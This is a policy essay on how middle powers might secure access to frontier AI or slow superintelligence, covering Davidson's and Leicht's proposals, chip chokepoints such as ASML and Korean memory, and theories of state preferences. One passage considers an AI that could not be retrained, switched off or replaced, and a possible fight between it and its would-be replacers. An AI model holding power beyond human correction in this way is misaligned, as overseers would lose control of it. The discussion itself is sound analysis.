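Tom Davidson of Forethought has proposed a two-stage plan for seeking access, meant for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would first keep as much economic and military weight as possible while AI improves, then use that weight to make sure the superintelligence America builds will refuse to help crush them. Success at either stage would be enough.

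The first stage depends on frontier models. Middle powers should insist that their companies get the same commercial terms as American ones, and that their armed forces get comparable access. Davidson suggests several ways to make a refusal expensive:

- Build secure data centres for the laboratories in exchange for guaranteed access.
- Adopt AI widely, so that the laboratories would lose valuable customers by cutting them off.
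- Buy large stakes in the laboratories once they sell shares to the public.
- Support American foreign policy, so that Washington benefits from strong allies.
- Maintain a relationship with China that is good enough to be a real alternative.

The plan's leverage comes from the last of these. If America withheld its models and China did not, the allies could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians now discuss. He also suggests a more extreme measure for later, "kill switches" that would let the allies destroy American data centres if America broke its promise. If the allies were strong enough to make America accept kill switches, they would have little need for them.

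Trump's ban on foreign data centres threatened the data-centre idea within months. If he enforces the ban, it will remove the easiest bargain on the list. The ban also shows a general weakness of the plan, since a laboratory may sincerely promise access that its government later forbids.

If the first stage fails and one country is heading for total dominance, Davidson proposes that middle powers demand a slowdown. He thinks the United States may refuse, because it would give up a lot by pausing if the risk of losing control of AI is low, and a pause only postpones superintelligence. He therefore proposes that middle powers also demand that the system be built so that it never attacks other countries or interferes with their sovereignty. On the optimistic view, America would lose little by agreeing, because it could still grow as rich as it liked and would give up only conquests it doesn't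 particularly want.

The promise would bind the United States only if it could not later retrain the system, switch it off, or build a stronger one without the restriction. That would mean handing military and political power to an AI permanently. To confirm that the promise was binding, inspectors would need to know who would win a fight between that AI and everyone who might want to replace it, which Davidson compares to predicting the result of a civil war. Examining how engineers trained the model wouldn't be enough. The smaller requests he suggests making now are more practical. Allies could ask to see the specifications that govern AI used in the American government, and argue for military AI that obeys international law.

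### Would most of the gains arise outside the United States?

Davidson gives two reasons why access might keep middle powers rich without the second stage. First, AI companies may capture only a small part of the value AI creates, because AI has to be combined with factories, workers, expert knowledge and business relationships. Second, most of these things are outside the United States, so most of the gains should be too. He offers the argument as a hope and gives no figures.

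GDP is a rough guide to where these complementary resources are. By the IMF estimates for 2025 used earlier, the United States has about 26 per cent of world output, China about 17 per cent and everyone else 57 per cent. The EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea together have 29 per cent, slightly more than the United States.

The share of AI's gains that goes abroad also depends on how much the AI companies keep. Suppose these companies are all American and AI adds value everywhere in proportion to GDP. If they keep a tenth of the gains, about two thirds goes to people outside the United States. If they keep half, the foreign share falls to 37 per cent. Foreigners receive the majority only if the companies keep less than about 32 per cent. If American businesses also adopt AI twice as intensively as foreign ones, that limit drops to about 15 per cent.

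The claim is plausible for the early years, provided that competition keeps the price of AI low and other countries adopt it quickly. It is much weaker after that. Davidson starts from the possibility that the United States might produce 99 per cent of world GDP, which could happen only if AI and robots could replace most of the factories and workers in other countries. Having those factories and workers on their territory would then no longer protect these countries. Gaining a great deal from American AI also wouldn't necessarily give a country more bargaining power, because it would have more money but also lose more if Washington cut it off.

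### Four possible worlds

The value of access depends on how fast AI improves and on whether cheap models stay nearly as good as the best ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) uses these two variables to define four scenarios, and calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". The variables are related, since an approach that needs huge amounts of computing power could produce both rapid progress and a large gap. The world may also move from one scenario to another.

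In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds systems that rivals can't copy, partly because labs have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies press for tight limits on who may use the most powerful models. It already showed in June 2026 that it was willing to withdraw foreign access temporarily. For some middle powers, the best option is to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

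The other worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage. Their placement and the advice for them are inferred from the axes and the names. Tiered Access presumably combines slow progress with a large gap. The best models are still scarce, but a country excluded from the top tier falls behind more gradually, so it has time to negotiate a better place and work out which of its industries need the best models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* treats the question of where "good enough" AI will do as critical and often unresolved.

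In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the gap is small, so almost anyone can obtain very capable AI and the danger is being slow to use it. A government would concentrate on electricity, flexible labour markets and retraining, and subsidising a national model would be a poor use of its money. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the gap is small, so the same measures still help but are less urgent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* fits this scenario best. It presents middle powers as states that have working economies and bureaucracies to transform and don't need to win the race to build AI.

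Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider supply-chain chokepoints useful in almost every future, and advise governments to keep their options open because they don't know which of these worlds they will get. Chokepoints are most valuable where AI most threatens a middle power's standing. Leicht's exception is also most likely there, because a country shut out of the best models would have a motive to slow AI and, if it supplied chip equipment, might have the means. In the worlds with a small gap, it would have less reason to try. Withholding equipment could still delay future models, but could not remove capable ones that anyone can already download.

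### Leicht's $500 billion laboratory

A middle power that expects Chokepoint World and distrusts America could want a frontier model of its own. Leicht estimates that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build one. He says he is not a chip expert and his figures could be well off, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost ($ billion) |
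|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to write code at the start | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

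*Estimates from Leicht; own addition.*

The most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join while they need American security guarantees. Spread over four years, the cost would be about 0.5 per cent of the three founders' combined GDP, which they could afford if they really wanted to. To discourage defection, members would commit most of the money and computing power in a form they couldn't take back.

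The project would run like an American laboratory, with a small group of respected researchers in charge and officials kept out of technical decisions. It would need to hire people from the leading laboratories, partly for the methods they would bring. If all went well, it might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch.

The laboratory would also depend on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and Washington could block the sales. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold the chip-making machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips that Nvidia and the American laboratories need. He considers this more promising than the usual threats involving ASML, because the whole coalition would be behind it and because it would also put pressure on Nvidia, which needs those supplies to stay in business and could lobby Washington. The demand is also modest, since America would only have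 to keep selling chips to a project it probably expects to fail. A coalition that wanted to stop superintelligence would have to use the same threat to demand far more. It could not easily pursue both goals, because Leicht's plan commits nearly all of the members' leverage to protecting the laboratory.

Leicht dismisses a cheaper project that would stay a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if America restricts its best models, second-best ones won't protect anyone, and if it doesn't, importing is simpler. This argument is too strict, because a slightly inferior model under domestic control could still keep hospitals and ministries running if access to American models were cut off. Leicht acknowledges such uses, but thinks governments should fund them through ordinary industrial policy.

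Leicht doesn't expect the full project to happen, because it would require very cautious finance ministries to risk $500 billion on what they regard as a speculative technology. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that it makes a case for doing nothing. Leicht does, however, advise middle powers to seek access deals, attract American investment and integrate foreign models into domestic industry.

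### Four strategies and the pace of AI

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies to middle powers: align with one superpower, hedge between suppliers, pool resources with other middle powers, or specialise in part of the supply chain. These strategies differ in how much independence they offer and how they would affect the speed of AI development.

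A state that aligns with a superpower commits fully to that superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Chatham House thinks this is the most coherent course for many middle powers because it spares them the expense of developing a speciality or building alliances with one another. ECFR is more worried about coercion, and notes that even Britain's special relationship with the United States began to erode when Washington used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation.

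Alignment with a patron would probably speed up AI development. The ally contributes customers and capital, and sometimes land and electricity. An ally that could connect a site to power a year sooner may help its patron considerably, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Trump's ban on building abroad would block much of this help, though allied money and components could still reach data centres in America.

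Hedging between the United States and China is more common than it might seem. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led group for AI supply chains, in June 2026, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, Kazakhstan has also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia while attracting record Chinese investment. Hedging may become harder, because the US State Department has since warned that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they participate substantively in competing initiatives.

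Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should import frontier AI. A country that does so can hedge among companies as well as between superpowers. Buying from several companies protects it if one fails or changes its policy, but protects it less if they all answer to the same government. Gupta (2026) finds in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that armed forces can't avoid relying on foreign suppliers by building their own systems, because they still need foreign chips, models and cloud services.

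Hedging would leave the pace of AI roughly unchanged, because it gives both superpowers a little more revenue and doesn't require either to build less. A hedger would normally threaten to change suppliers to get better terms. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes this kind of leverage, with India, France and Japan combining their strengths and being ready to move to open models if America restricts access.

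Middle powers could pool resources in projects of very different sizes. Leicht's laboratory would probably speed up AI if it succeeded. It would at first compete with American companies for scarce chips, which could slow them slightly, but it would later become a third contender and give the United States and China another reason to hurry. ECFR prefers joint research into alternatives to today's methods, in areas such as robotics. Leicht regards this research as a long shot. If it failed, the pace of AI would stay the same. If it produced a much cheaper way to build frontier models, the leaders could use that method too, and they have far more computers. The looser cooperation that Brookings favours aims to preserve a choice between American and Chinese technology, and would probably make little difference to the speed of either.

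A pooled laboratory could also help slow AI later, because its owners would have something to give up in negotiations. Davidson says one benefit of stronger middle powers is that they could press the superpowers for a pause, but he concedes that alerting these countries to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

Specialisation means becoming hard to replace in one part of the supply chain. Chatham House recommends that governments screen foreign investment so that outsiders can't buy specialised companies, and that they offer specialised capabilities to AI laboratories in return for long-term access to models or computing power. While trade continues, specialisation speeds up AI, because better machines, memory chips and materials make data centres cheaper or more powerful. It also gives a state something it could later withhold, but by then its government would have spent years helping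 the industry grow, and the companies that profited would be among the first to oppose an export ban.

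## The view that ideology and domestic politics decide

Conjecture and ControlAI tell middle powers to stop superintelligence, while Leicht tells them to secure access to it, and both sides appeal to the national interest. They agree on most of the facts about chips and money, but disagree about how likely a foreign superintelligence is to end a country's independence and how other governments would respond. A minister who wanted to follow the national interest would still have to settle those questions, and then decide how much income the country's independence is worth.

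Many scholars of politics therefore doubt that national interest predicts much by itself. In the standard picture of a decision, a politician has preferences, faces constraints and chooses among the available actions. The economist Rodrik argues in *When Ideas Trump Interests* that all three depend on ideas. A cabinet can't consider a chip embargo until somebody has thought of one, and its estimate of the harm to its own country will depend on its theory of how Washington behaves.

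### Where preferences come from

In *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), the political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane distinguish world views, such as a religion, from principled beliefs about right and wrong and causal beliefs about what leads to what. Leaders who can't foresee the results of their actions use such beliefs as road maps. Governments that would all accept any of several agreements may settle on the one that a shared idea makes obvious. Once officials have written an idea into laws and agencies, it can go on shaping policy after its supporters have left. Goldstein and Keohane take self-interest as the baseline and credit ideas only with what it leaves unexplained. Self-interest could leave a great deal unexplained in AI policy, because nobody can work out the consequences of superintelligence from experience.

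Wendt (1992) goes further in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, arguing that states' interests depend on identity. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are weak neighbours of the same superpower. British missiles never alarmed Americans as Soviet ones did. Wendt describes a range of relations between states. At one end, each state treats another's gain as its own loss. In the middle, states care about their own security and are indifferent to everyone else's. At the far end, they regard the security of each as the responsibility of all. A government at the first end would see an American superintelligence as a threat, while one at the far end might see it as a shared asset, even if the two had the same trade figures and military strength.

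In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, Wendt accepts that an actor that keeps misjudging its objective interests will eventually perish. He also calls his comparison of states with people "merely suggestive", and sets domestic politics aside to isolate what states learn from dealing with one another.

Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* starts with domestic politics. Individuals and private groups make demands that may come from their values and national identity, or from what they gain or lose through trade. The rules of representation in political institutions give some of them more influence than others, and the government pursues what the influential ones want. A narrow group that controls policy can take the benefits and leave everyone else with the burdens.

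This view implies fairly clearly that a government might decline to slow AI even if slowing it would make the country better off, because the people who would lose are better organised than the people who would gain. An embargo on chip-making machines, for example, would impose large losses on a few companies and their workers, who would know exactly what they were losing. The benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, would be spread across the whole world. Moravcsik also expects people to defend existing investments harder than they pursue new gains.

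Moravcsik separates preferences from strategies. A country that raises military spending because its rival has done so has changed its strategy but not its preferences. If it raises spending because a new ruling elite believes in conquest, its preferences have changed. Strong preferences can partly make up for weak capabilities, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the weaker side cared more. Middle powers that really fear for their survival should therefore be better able to offset their weakness than those whose commitment is shallow.

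Wendt and Moravcsik would give campaigners different advice. If Wendt is right, working together in a coalition could change what its members want, so a government that joined for tactical reasons might later stay out of loyalty. Moravcsik argues that preferences exist before governments start bargaining, so campaigners would have to change what influential groups want, or which groups have influence, before then.

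### Why states build the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for these theories, because national security should matter most where the stakes are highest. The usual explanation is that a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious military threat that it can't meet in another way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, calls this the security model and adds two others. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own careers or budgets, and foreign threats give them the opportunity. In the norms model, a state builds the bomb as a symbol of being a modern state, much as it might set up a national airline.

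India is Sagan's best case for domestic politics. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war. American intelligence had estimated that India could test by 1967 or 1968, but India waited until 1974. It neither ran a crash programme nor consistently sought protection from a nuclear power. Instead, its officials argued over whether to build a bomb. Prime Minister Shastri thought it too expensive, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission lobbied for it, and the commission's next head halted the preparations.

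When Indira Gandhi finally approved a test, she consulted a small circle of advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly learned of it ten days before it took place, and the foreign minister two days before. Gandhi was then facing a recession, riots and a rail strike. Her public support rose by a third in the month after the explosion, and 90 per cent of the literate adults who had heard of it said they were proud.

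Gandhi never explained her decision, and Sagan admits that the evidence doesn't prove his account. But it is hard to see why a government acting mainly on security grounds would leave its defence minister out of the decision. A defender of the security model could still point out that the United States had sent an aircraft carrier towards India during the 1971 war with Pakistan.

South Africa shows that official explanations can be unreliable. President de Klerk said in 1993 that the country had built its bombs because of a Soviet threat, and mentioned the Cuban troops who reached Angola in 1975. But South African scientists had already tested a scale model in May 1974, and the prime minister approved a small number of devices later that year. The first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. Sagan thinks the programme began as a project of the nuclear and mining industries, and that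 the military justification came later.

Sagan illustrates the norms model with Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s. On the security account, it did so because it didn't regard Russia as a major threat and had American assurances. Sagan gives more weight to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had changed how new nuclear states were seen. A country that built a bomb in the 1960s joined France and China, but one that kept a bomb in the 1990s risked being grouped with Iraq and North Korea. This is a weaker case than India, since Ukraine also lacked operational control of the weapons and received money for giving them up. Sagan also stresses that norms spread with the backing of powerful states. A norm against superintelligence would have no such backing while Washington and Beijing were racing to build it.

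In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans analysed leaders' speeches for how they saw their nation in relation to others. He argues that the leaders most likely to want a bomb combine fear of an outside enemy with pride in their own country's strength, and he calls them oppositional nationalists. Australia illustrates this. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, distrusted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and backed a reactor that could have supplied material for weapons. His successor shelved the reactor in 1971, largely because of its cost, and Gough Whitlam's government ratified the treaty in 1973. Policy changed with the leaders, even though Australia's neighbourhood had not become much safer and Britain was withdrawing its forces from the region.

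Etel Solingen focuses on the coalition that supports the government. As Sagan summarises her work, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear competition when banks, exporters and others who wanted access to world markets gained influence over policy. This is hard to explain with the security model, because Argentina had just lost the 1982 Falklands War to a nuclear power, which should have made a bomb more attractive. Hymans argues instead that Argentina's leaders never wanted a bomb. If he is right, Solingen's coalitions had less to restrain than her account suggests.

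In her argument, a coalition that depends on foreign markets had good reason to drop a bomb programme because the programme endangered its trade. The same coalition would have good reason to oppose an embargo on American AI. Openness to the world economy may therefore favour restraint on nuclear weapons but access to AI.

Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares several cases and concludes that neither of Sagan's alternatives can replace the security model. He argues that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security concerns shape both. This is plausible for states under severe threat, but it doesn't explain as well why India waited ten years, or why Gorton and Whitlam drew different conclusions from nearly the same strategic situation.

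The nuclear cases also concern governments' decisions about their own programmes. Gandhi could order a test and de Klerk could dismantle six bombs without anyone else's consent. A middle power that wants to slow AI has to change what happens in California and China, so its leader's convictions can explain why it tries much better than they can predict whether it will succeed.

### When money makes a bargain worse

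An incentive ordinarily makes a deal more attractive, but some people treat certain issues as sacred and resent any offer to trade them for money. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2007, with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They first asked participants whether compromise on an issue such as land or the refugees' right of return could ever be permissible. About 46 per cent of the settlers and more than 80 per cent of the refugees said it never could.

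The researchers then showed each participant one of three hypothetical peace deals. The basic deal required a compromise on the sacred issue. The second added a generous material benefit for the participant's own side. The third instead added a symbolic concession, in which the adversary also gave up something sacred to it. Among participants who ruled out compromise, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence compared with the basic deal, while the adversary's concession reduced both. The material benefit produced no such backlash among participants who saw the issue as an ordinary one.

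A related 2010 study by Morteza Dehghani, Atran, Ginges and others found the same backlash among a small minority of Iranians when the issue was their country's nuclear energy programme, but not when it was nuclear weapons. A technology can evidently become sacred to some people within a few decades, but it may not be the one that most worries foreigners.

Cabinets make decisions under very different conditions from the participants in these experiments, who judged imaginary deals and faced no consequences for their anger. A government has a finance ministry that will consider how much money is on offer, coalition partners who may not share the leader's feelings, and voters who can remove it. Ministers can also accept a payment and call it something else. The results probably apply best where one committed leader makes the decision, or where a committed minority can bring down a government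 that compromises. Nobody has shown that any middle-power government regards slowing AI, or building it, as sacred in this sense.

### The convictions in AI policy

Technological nationalism is the belief that a great nation should master the leading technologies of its time. Its adherents value a domestic AI model even if a foreign one is cheaper and better, so they will usually want to speed up AI development at home. They may still welcome restrictions that fall mainly on foreign companies.

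Believers in precaution think that whoever introduces a dangerous technology should have to show that it is safe. The EU's treaties apply this idea to environmental policy. Precaution gives the most direct support for slowing AI, if officials apply it to training as well as to products on sale. Those who put human rights first have tended to focus on surveillance, discrimination and the use of AI by police and courts. A government could meet all their demands about how people use AI without delaying any frontier model.

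The belief that development comes first is strongest in poorer countries. Its supporters say that rich countries became rich without such limits and should not now deny others a tool for health care and education. They could accept a halt to superintelligence if ordinary AI stayed cheap, but they have reason to suspect that restrictions designed by rich countries will protect rich countries' companies.

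Each of these convictions also serves someone's financial interests, though that doesn't make it insincere. National champions benefit from technological nationalism, and a government that wants investment can describe its position as "development first".

### What the public wants

If domestic groups shape preferences, public opinion should matter, at least in democracies. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries on the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. About half were more concerned than excited in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16 per cent were in South Korea. South Korea's low level of concern is unhelpful for a coalition against superintelligence, because the country makes memory chips that AI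 data centres need.

A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, also from 2025, found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. Neither result shows that people want AI slowed, because someone may want rules against deepfakes and also want the next model as soon as possible.

A YouGov poll for ControlAI in early 2025 came closer to the question, though it covered only Britain. Sixty per cent of the 2,344 adults surveyed favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, and support would probably have been lower if the poll question had mentioned American tariffs or lost data centres.

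These polls suggest that many people would sympathize with a government that chose to restrain AI. They are much weaker evidence that voters would force it to act. Opinion can also follow policy, as it did in India, where Gandhi's popularity rose after the test. All three polls predate the laboratory heads' calls for a slower pace, so they may understate current concern.

### Doubting the danger

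Two governments with the same values may act differently because one expects superintelligence within five years and the other thinks talk of it is marketing. The second may be just as cautious and care as much about human life, but it has no reason to stop something it believes nobody can build, so it will focus on other risks.

Mukand and Rodrik, in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, make a similar distinction between politics about how the world works and politics about who people are. The distinction matters because evidence can change a factual belief. A minister who doubts AGI might reconsider after seeing a model do a month of research unaided. The same demonstration could make a technological nationalist want a national laboratory even more. Campaigners who treat every refusal as a clash of values may therefore be wasting their time arguing about values with ministers who would agree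 with them if they believed the forecasts.

The two kinds of belief get mixed up. A government trying to attract data centres has a motive to find sceptical experts convincing, and one whose citizens distrust America may too easily believe alarming forecasts about American laboratories. People can also believe in AGI without fearing it.

### Telling the motives apart

Campbell (2002), in *Ideas, Politics, and Public Policy*, complains that studies of ideas often fail to show how an idea led to a policy. Jacobs (2013) explains why showing this is difficult. Ideas are hard to measure, they tend to occur together with other plausible causes, and much of their influence occurs where historians can't observe it. Two comparisons can still help.

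One way is to compare states with similar incentives. If two countries have similar economies, security needs and positions in the AI supply chain, but only one tries to restrain AI, incentives can't easily explain the difference. No two countries match exactly. Canada and Australia are both wealthy American allies, but Canada has an AI developer of its own and sends a far larger share of its exports to the United States. A change of government in one country, as with Gorton and his successors, often gives a cleaner comparison because the country's geography and place in the supply chain stay the same. Both kinds of comparison also have to account for what each government believes about AGI, because a difference in forecasts would otherwise look like a difference in ideology.

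The other comparison follows one state as its incentives change, as in the earlier example of the export ban and the tariff threat. If a government keeps its policy even when doing so seriously harms its interests, as New Zealand did with its nuclear ban, that is good evidence of conviction. A government that drops its policy may still have had convictions, but it cared less about them than about the new incentives. The change in incentives has to be large enough to matter, and the same people should stay in power. South Africa doesn't meet the second condition, because de Klerk took office just as the Cold War was ending.

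Trump's ban on foreign data centres could provide a test of this kind. Some governments may have kept quiet about the dangers of AI because they hoped to attract data centre investment. If the ban holds, those governments will have less to gain from silence and should become more willing to support restrictions. Governments that kept quiet because they didn't believe in the dangers should stay quiet.

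The sacred-values experiments suggest one more sign to look for, which is a government becoming more hostile when somebody improves the offer. A government that cares only about material gain shouldn't react this way, so the reaction would be unusually good evidence of conviction, unless the government was just holding out for more money.

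## What leverage middle powers hold over AI developers

A government that decides to slow AI, whether from fear or principle, needs leverage over developers. Middle powers have two sources of it. A few host the only companies that can perform certain steps in chip-making, and some, above all EU members, have markets where American developers want to sell.

### Who makes what

A chip can need more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). One missing input can halt production. But Akimitsu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that a steep rise in the price of one input barely changes the cost of the finished product, because each input is only a small part of it. A Dutch export tax on chip-making machines would raise money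 without slowing anyone much, so a supplier that wants to delay AI has to withhold the goods.

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Four equal companies score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Frontier-model usage scores only about 1,150, because a dozen providers share the market, while lithography for the most advanced chips scores 10,000. A high score shows where a single refusal to supply would hurt, but not whether the company or its government is free to refuse.

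Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them, about 70 a year. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by the former British AI official Dylan, explains that their mirrors come only from Zeiss in Germany. If ASML stopped delivering machines, factories could keep using their existing ones, so chip output would stop growing but wouldn't fall. If it also stopped servicing them, output would fall. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch news site IO+, reports that without servicing, yields at Chinese factories (the share of usable chips on each wafer) would decline within 12 to 18 months. That estimate is for older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). EUV machines are more delicate and might fail sooner.

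Japan supplies chipmakers with materials and tools. By most trade estimates, Japanese companies supply about 90 per cent of the light-sensitive coating needed for EUV printing, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for the machines that apply it. Factories keep limited stocks, so a complete halt in supply would probably hurt chipmakers within months. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chip materials bound for South Korea. Korean chipmakers found other sources and expanded domestic production, no major factory closed, and some Japanese exporters lost customers. But Japan kept granting licences, so the episode shows how buyers respond to a threat, not how they would respond to a full embargo.

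South Korea's leverage comes from high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in AI chips. Estimates for the third quarter of 2025 gave SK Hynix 57 per cent of the market, Samsung 22 per cent and the American company Micron 21 per cent. Those shares give a market concentration index of 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, the figure Akimitsu reports. The South Korean government could therefore halt nearly four fifths of world supply, and chip shipments would drop within weeks. But America would still have Micron, which would have a strong incentive to expand. South Korea also depends on selling chips of all kinds, which made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025.

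Taiwan makes over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to Small Wars Journal's *Porcupines, Silicon, and Alliances* (2026). Its largest company, TSMC, also does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. No other supplier could hurt American AI laboratories as badly or as quickly, but Taiwan is the least likely to try, because it has only 12 formal diplomatic allies left and would depend on American help if China attacked.

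The Gulf states offer money, energy and land. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in leading American laboratories, but other investors could replace them, and selling shares doesn't take money back out of a company. President Trump's ban on American data centres abroad would remove most of the bargaining power that Gulf sites provide. Britain has Arm, the main commercial licensor of processor designs, though customers can increasingly turn to RISC-V, an open alternative. A reader of Forethought's plan for middle powers noted that Google DeepMind is also still a British company and suggested a takeover as a last resort, but DeepMind's researchers could leave.

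| Step | Main suppliers | When a full cut-off would bite | Time to replace | Supplier's main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines and optics | Netherlands, Germany | 12–18 months | 5–10 years for the US, 10 or more for China | Nearly all of ASML's revenue |
| Coatings and related tools | Japan | 2–6 months | 2–5 years | Most advanced-chip sales of the companies involved |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | 1–3 months | 2–4 years | A large part of its biggest export industry |
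| Advanced chips and packaging | Taiwan | 1–3 months | 5 years or more | Most of TSMC's revenue, and perhaps American protection |
| Capital and sites | Gulf states | Up to a year | 1–2 years | Investment returns and access to American chips |

*Own rough estimates, for a complete cut-off of both leading countries and the factories that supply them. They assume small stockpiles.*

ASML's revenue was €32.7 billion in 2025, equal to nearly 3 per cent of Dutch GDP, although part of that goes to suppliers in other countries. An embargo broad enough to slow both leaders would have to cover TSMC and Samsung as well, and would leave ASML with almost no customers.

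### Could the superpowers replace them in a handful of years?

Conjecture and ControlAI expect the superpowers to build domestic supply chains within a handful of years. That looks too soon for lithography. The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. Seven years later, Chinese companies still make their AI chips with DUV machines, at a yield of about 40 per cent compared with the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says they can't shrink their circuits any further with these tools. Chinese toolmakers are catching up in easier areas, and their share of their home market has grown from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent now.

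Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if China met the 2028 target, its first working chips would come nine years after the ban, and mass production would still be a long way off.

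The United States would have a head start in building its own chip supply chain. It could seize ASML's light-source factory in San Diego and its large research site in Connecticut, but it would still need German mirrors, or years to learn how to make them. Chip fabrication is less of a problem. TSMC took about four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory in May 2020 to volume production there in late 2024, but it had its own experienced engineers and full access to ASML's machines and Japanese materials.

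Conjecture and ControlAI are probably right about memory and partly right about fabrication, but they underestimate their coalition's strongest source of leverage, lithography machines. An embargo on these machines would take a long time to work, however, and chips already in data centres would keep running. If the leaders' computing power would otherwise double every year, stopping all new chips for three years would leave them with an eighth of what they would have had. They would still have everything they have today, and researchers could keep finding better ways to use it. If superintelligence is three to five years away, as the laboratory leaders in Segal's account believe, an embargo on lithography machines alone may come too late unless it begins soon and includes servicing.

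### Who has directed ASML's exports

Chatham House treats ASML as the leading example of a middle power's supply-chain strength. The Dutch have restricted the company's exports several times, which provides some evidence of how much influence it gives them. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials who took part in the negotiations.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the 2019 ban on EUV sales to China was imposed under heavy American pressure. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China and asked its allies to follow. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and that June the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines. In October 2023 the United States extended the restrictions to older models without waiting for the Dutch government,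 citing the American parts in the machines.

Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the government took licensing of the older machines back from the Americans by adopting the American wording, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reported. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for the sake of Dutch security. She may have meant it, but the officials Dylan interviewed generally thought the Netherlands wouldn't have acted when it did without American pressure.

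The Dutch did win something. American officials described the October 2022 restrictions on American companies as a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would share the cost. ASML also got time to sell. Licences issued in September 2023 let it keep shipping the newly restricted machines to China until January 2024, and it reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. When American officials noticed the rush, the Dutch government revoked some of the licences.

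Dylan doubts that these events showed leverage. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the US government would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to hurt Chinese chip production. The strongest evidence is that no former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued alliances, and several said they should have pushed harder.

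This evidence is limited because Dylan spoke mostly to people from an administration that liked allies, about a dispute in which the Dutch never threatened to withhold anything from America. Such a threat might still work. But if the people negotiating about ASML didn't consider its monopoly, other middle powers shouldn't assume that negotiators will consider theirs.

### American parts in Dutch machines

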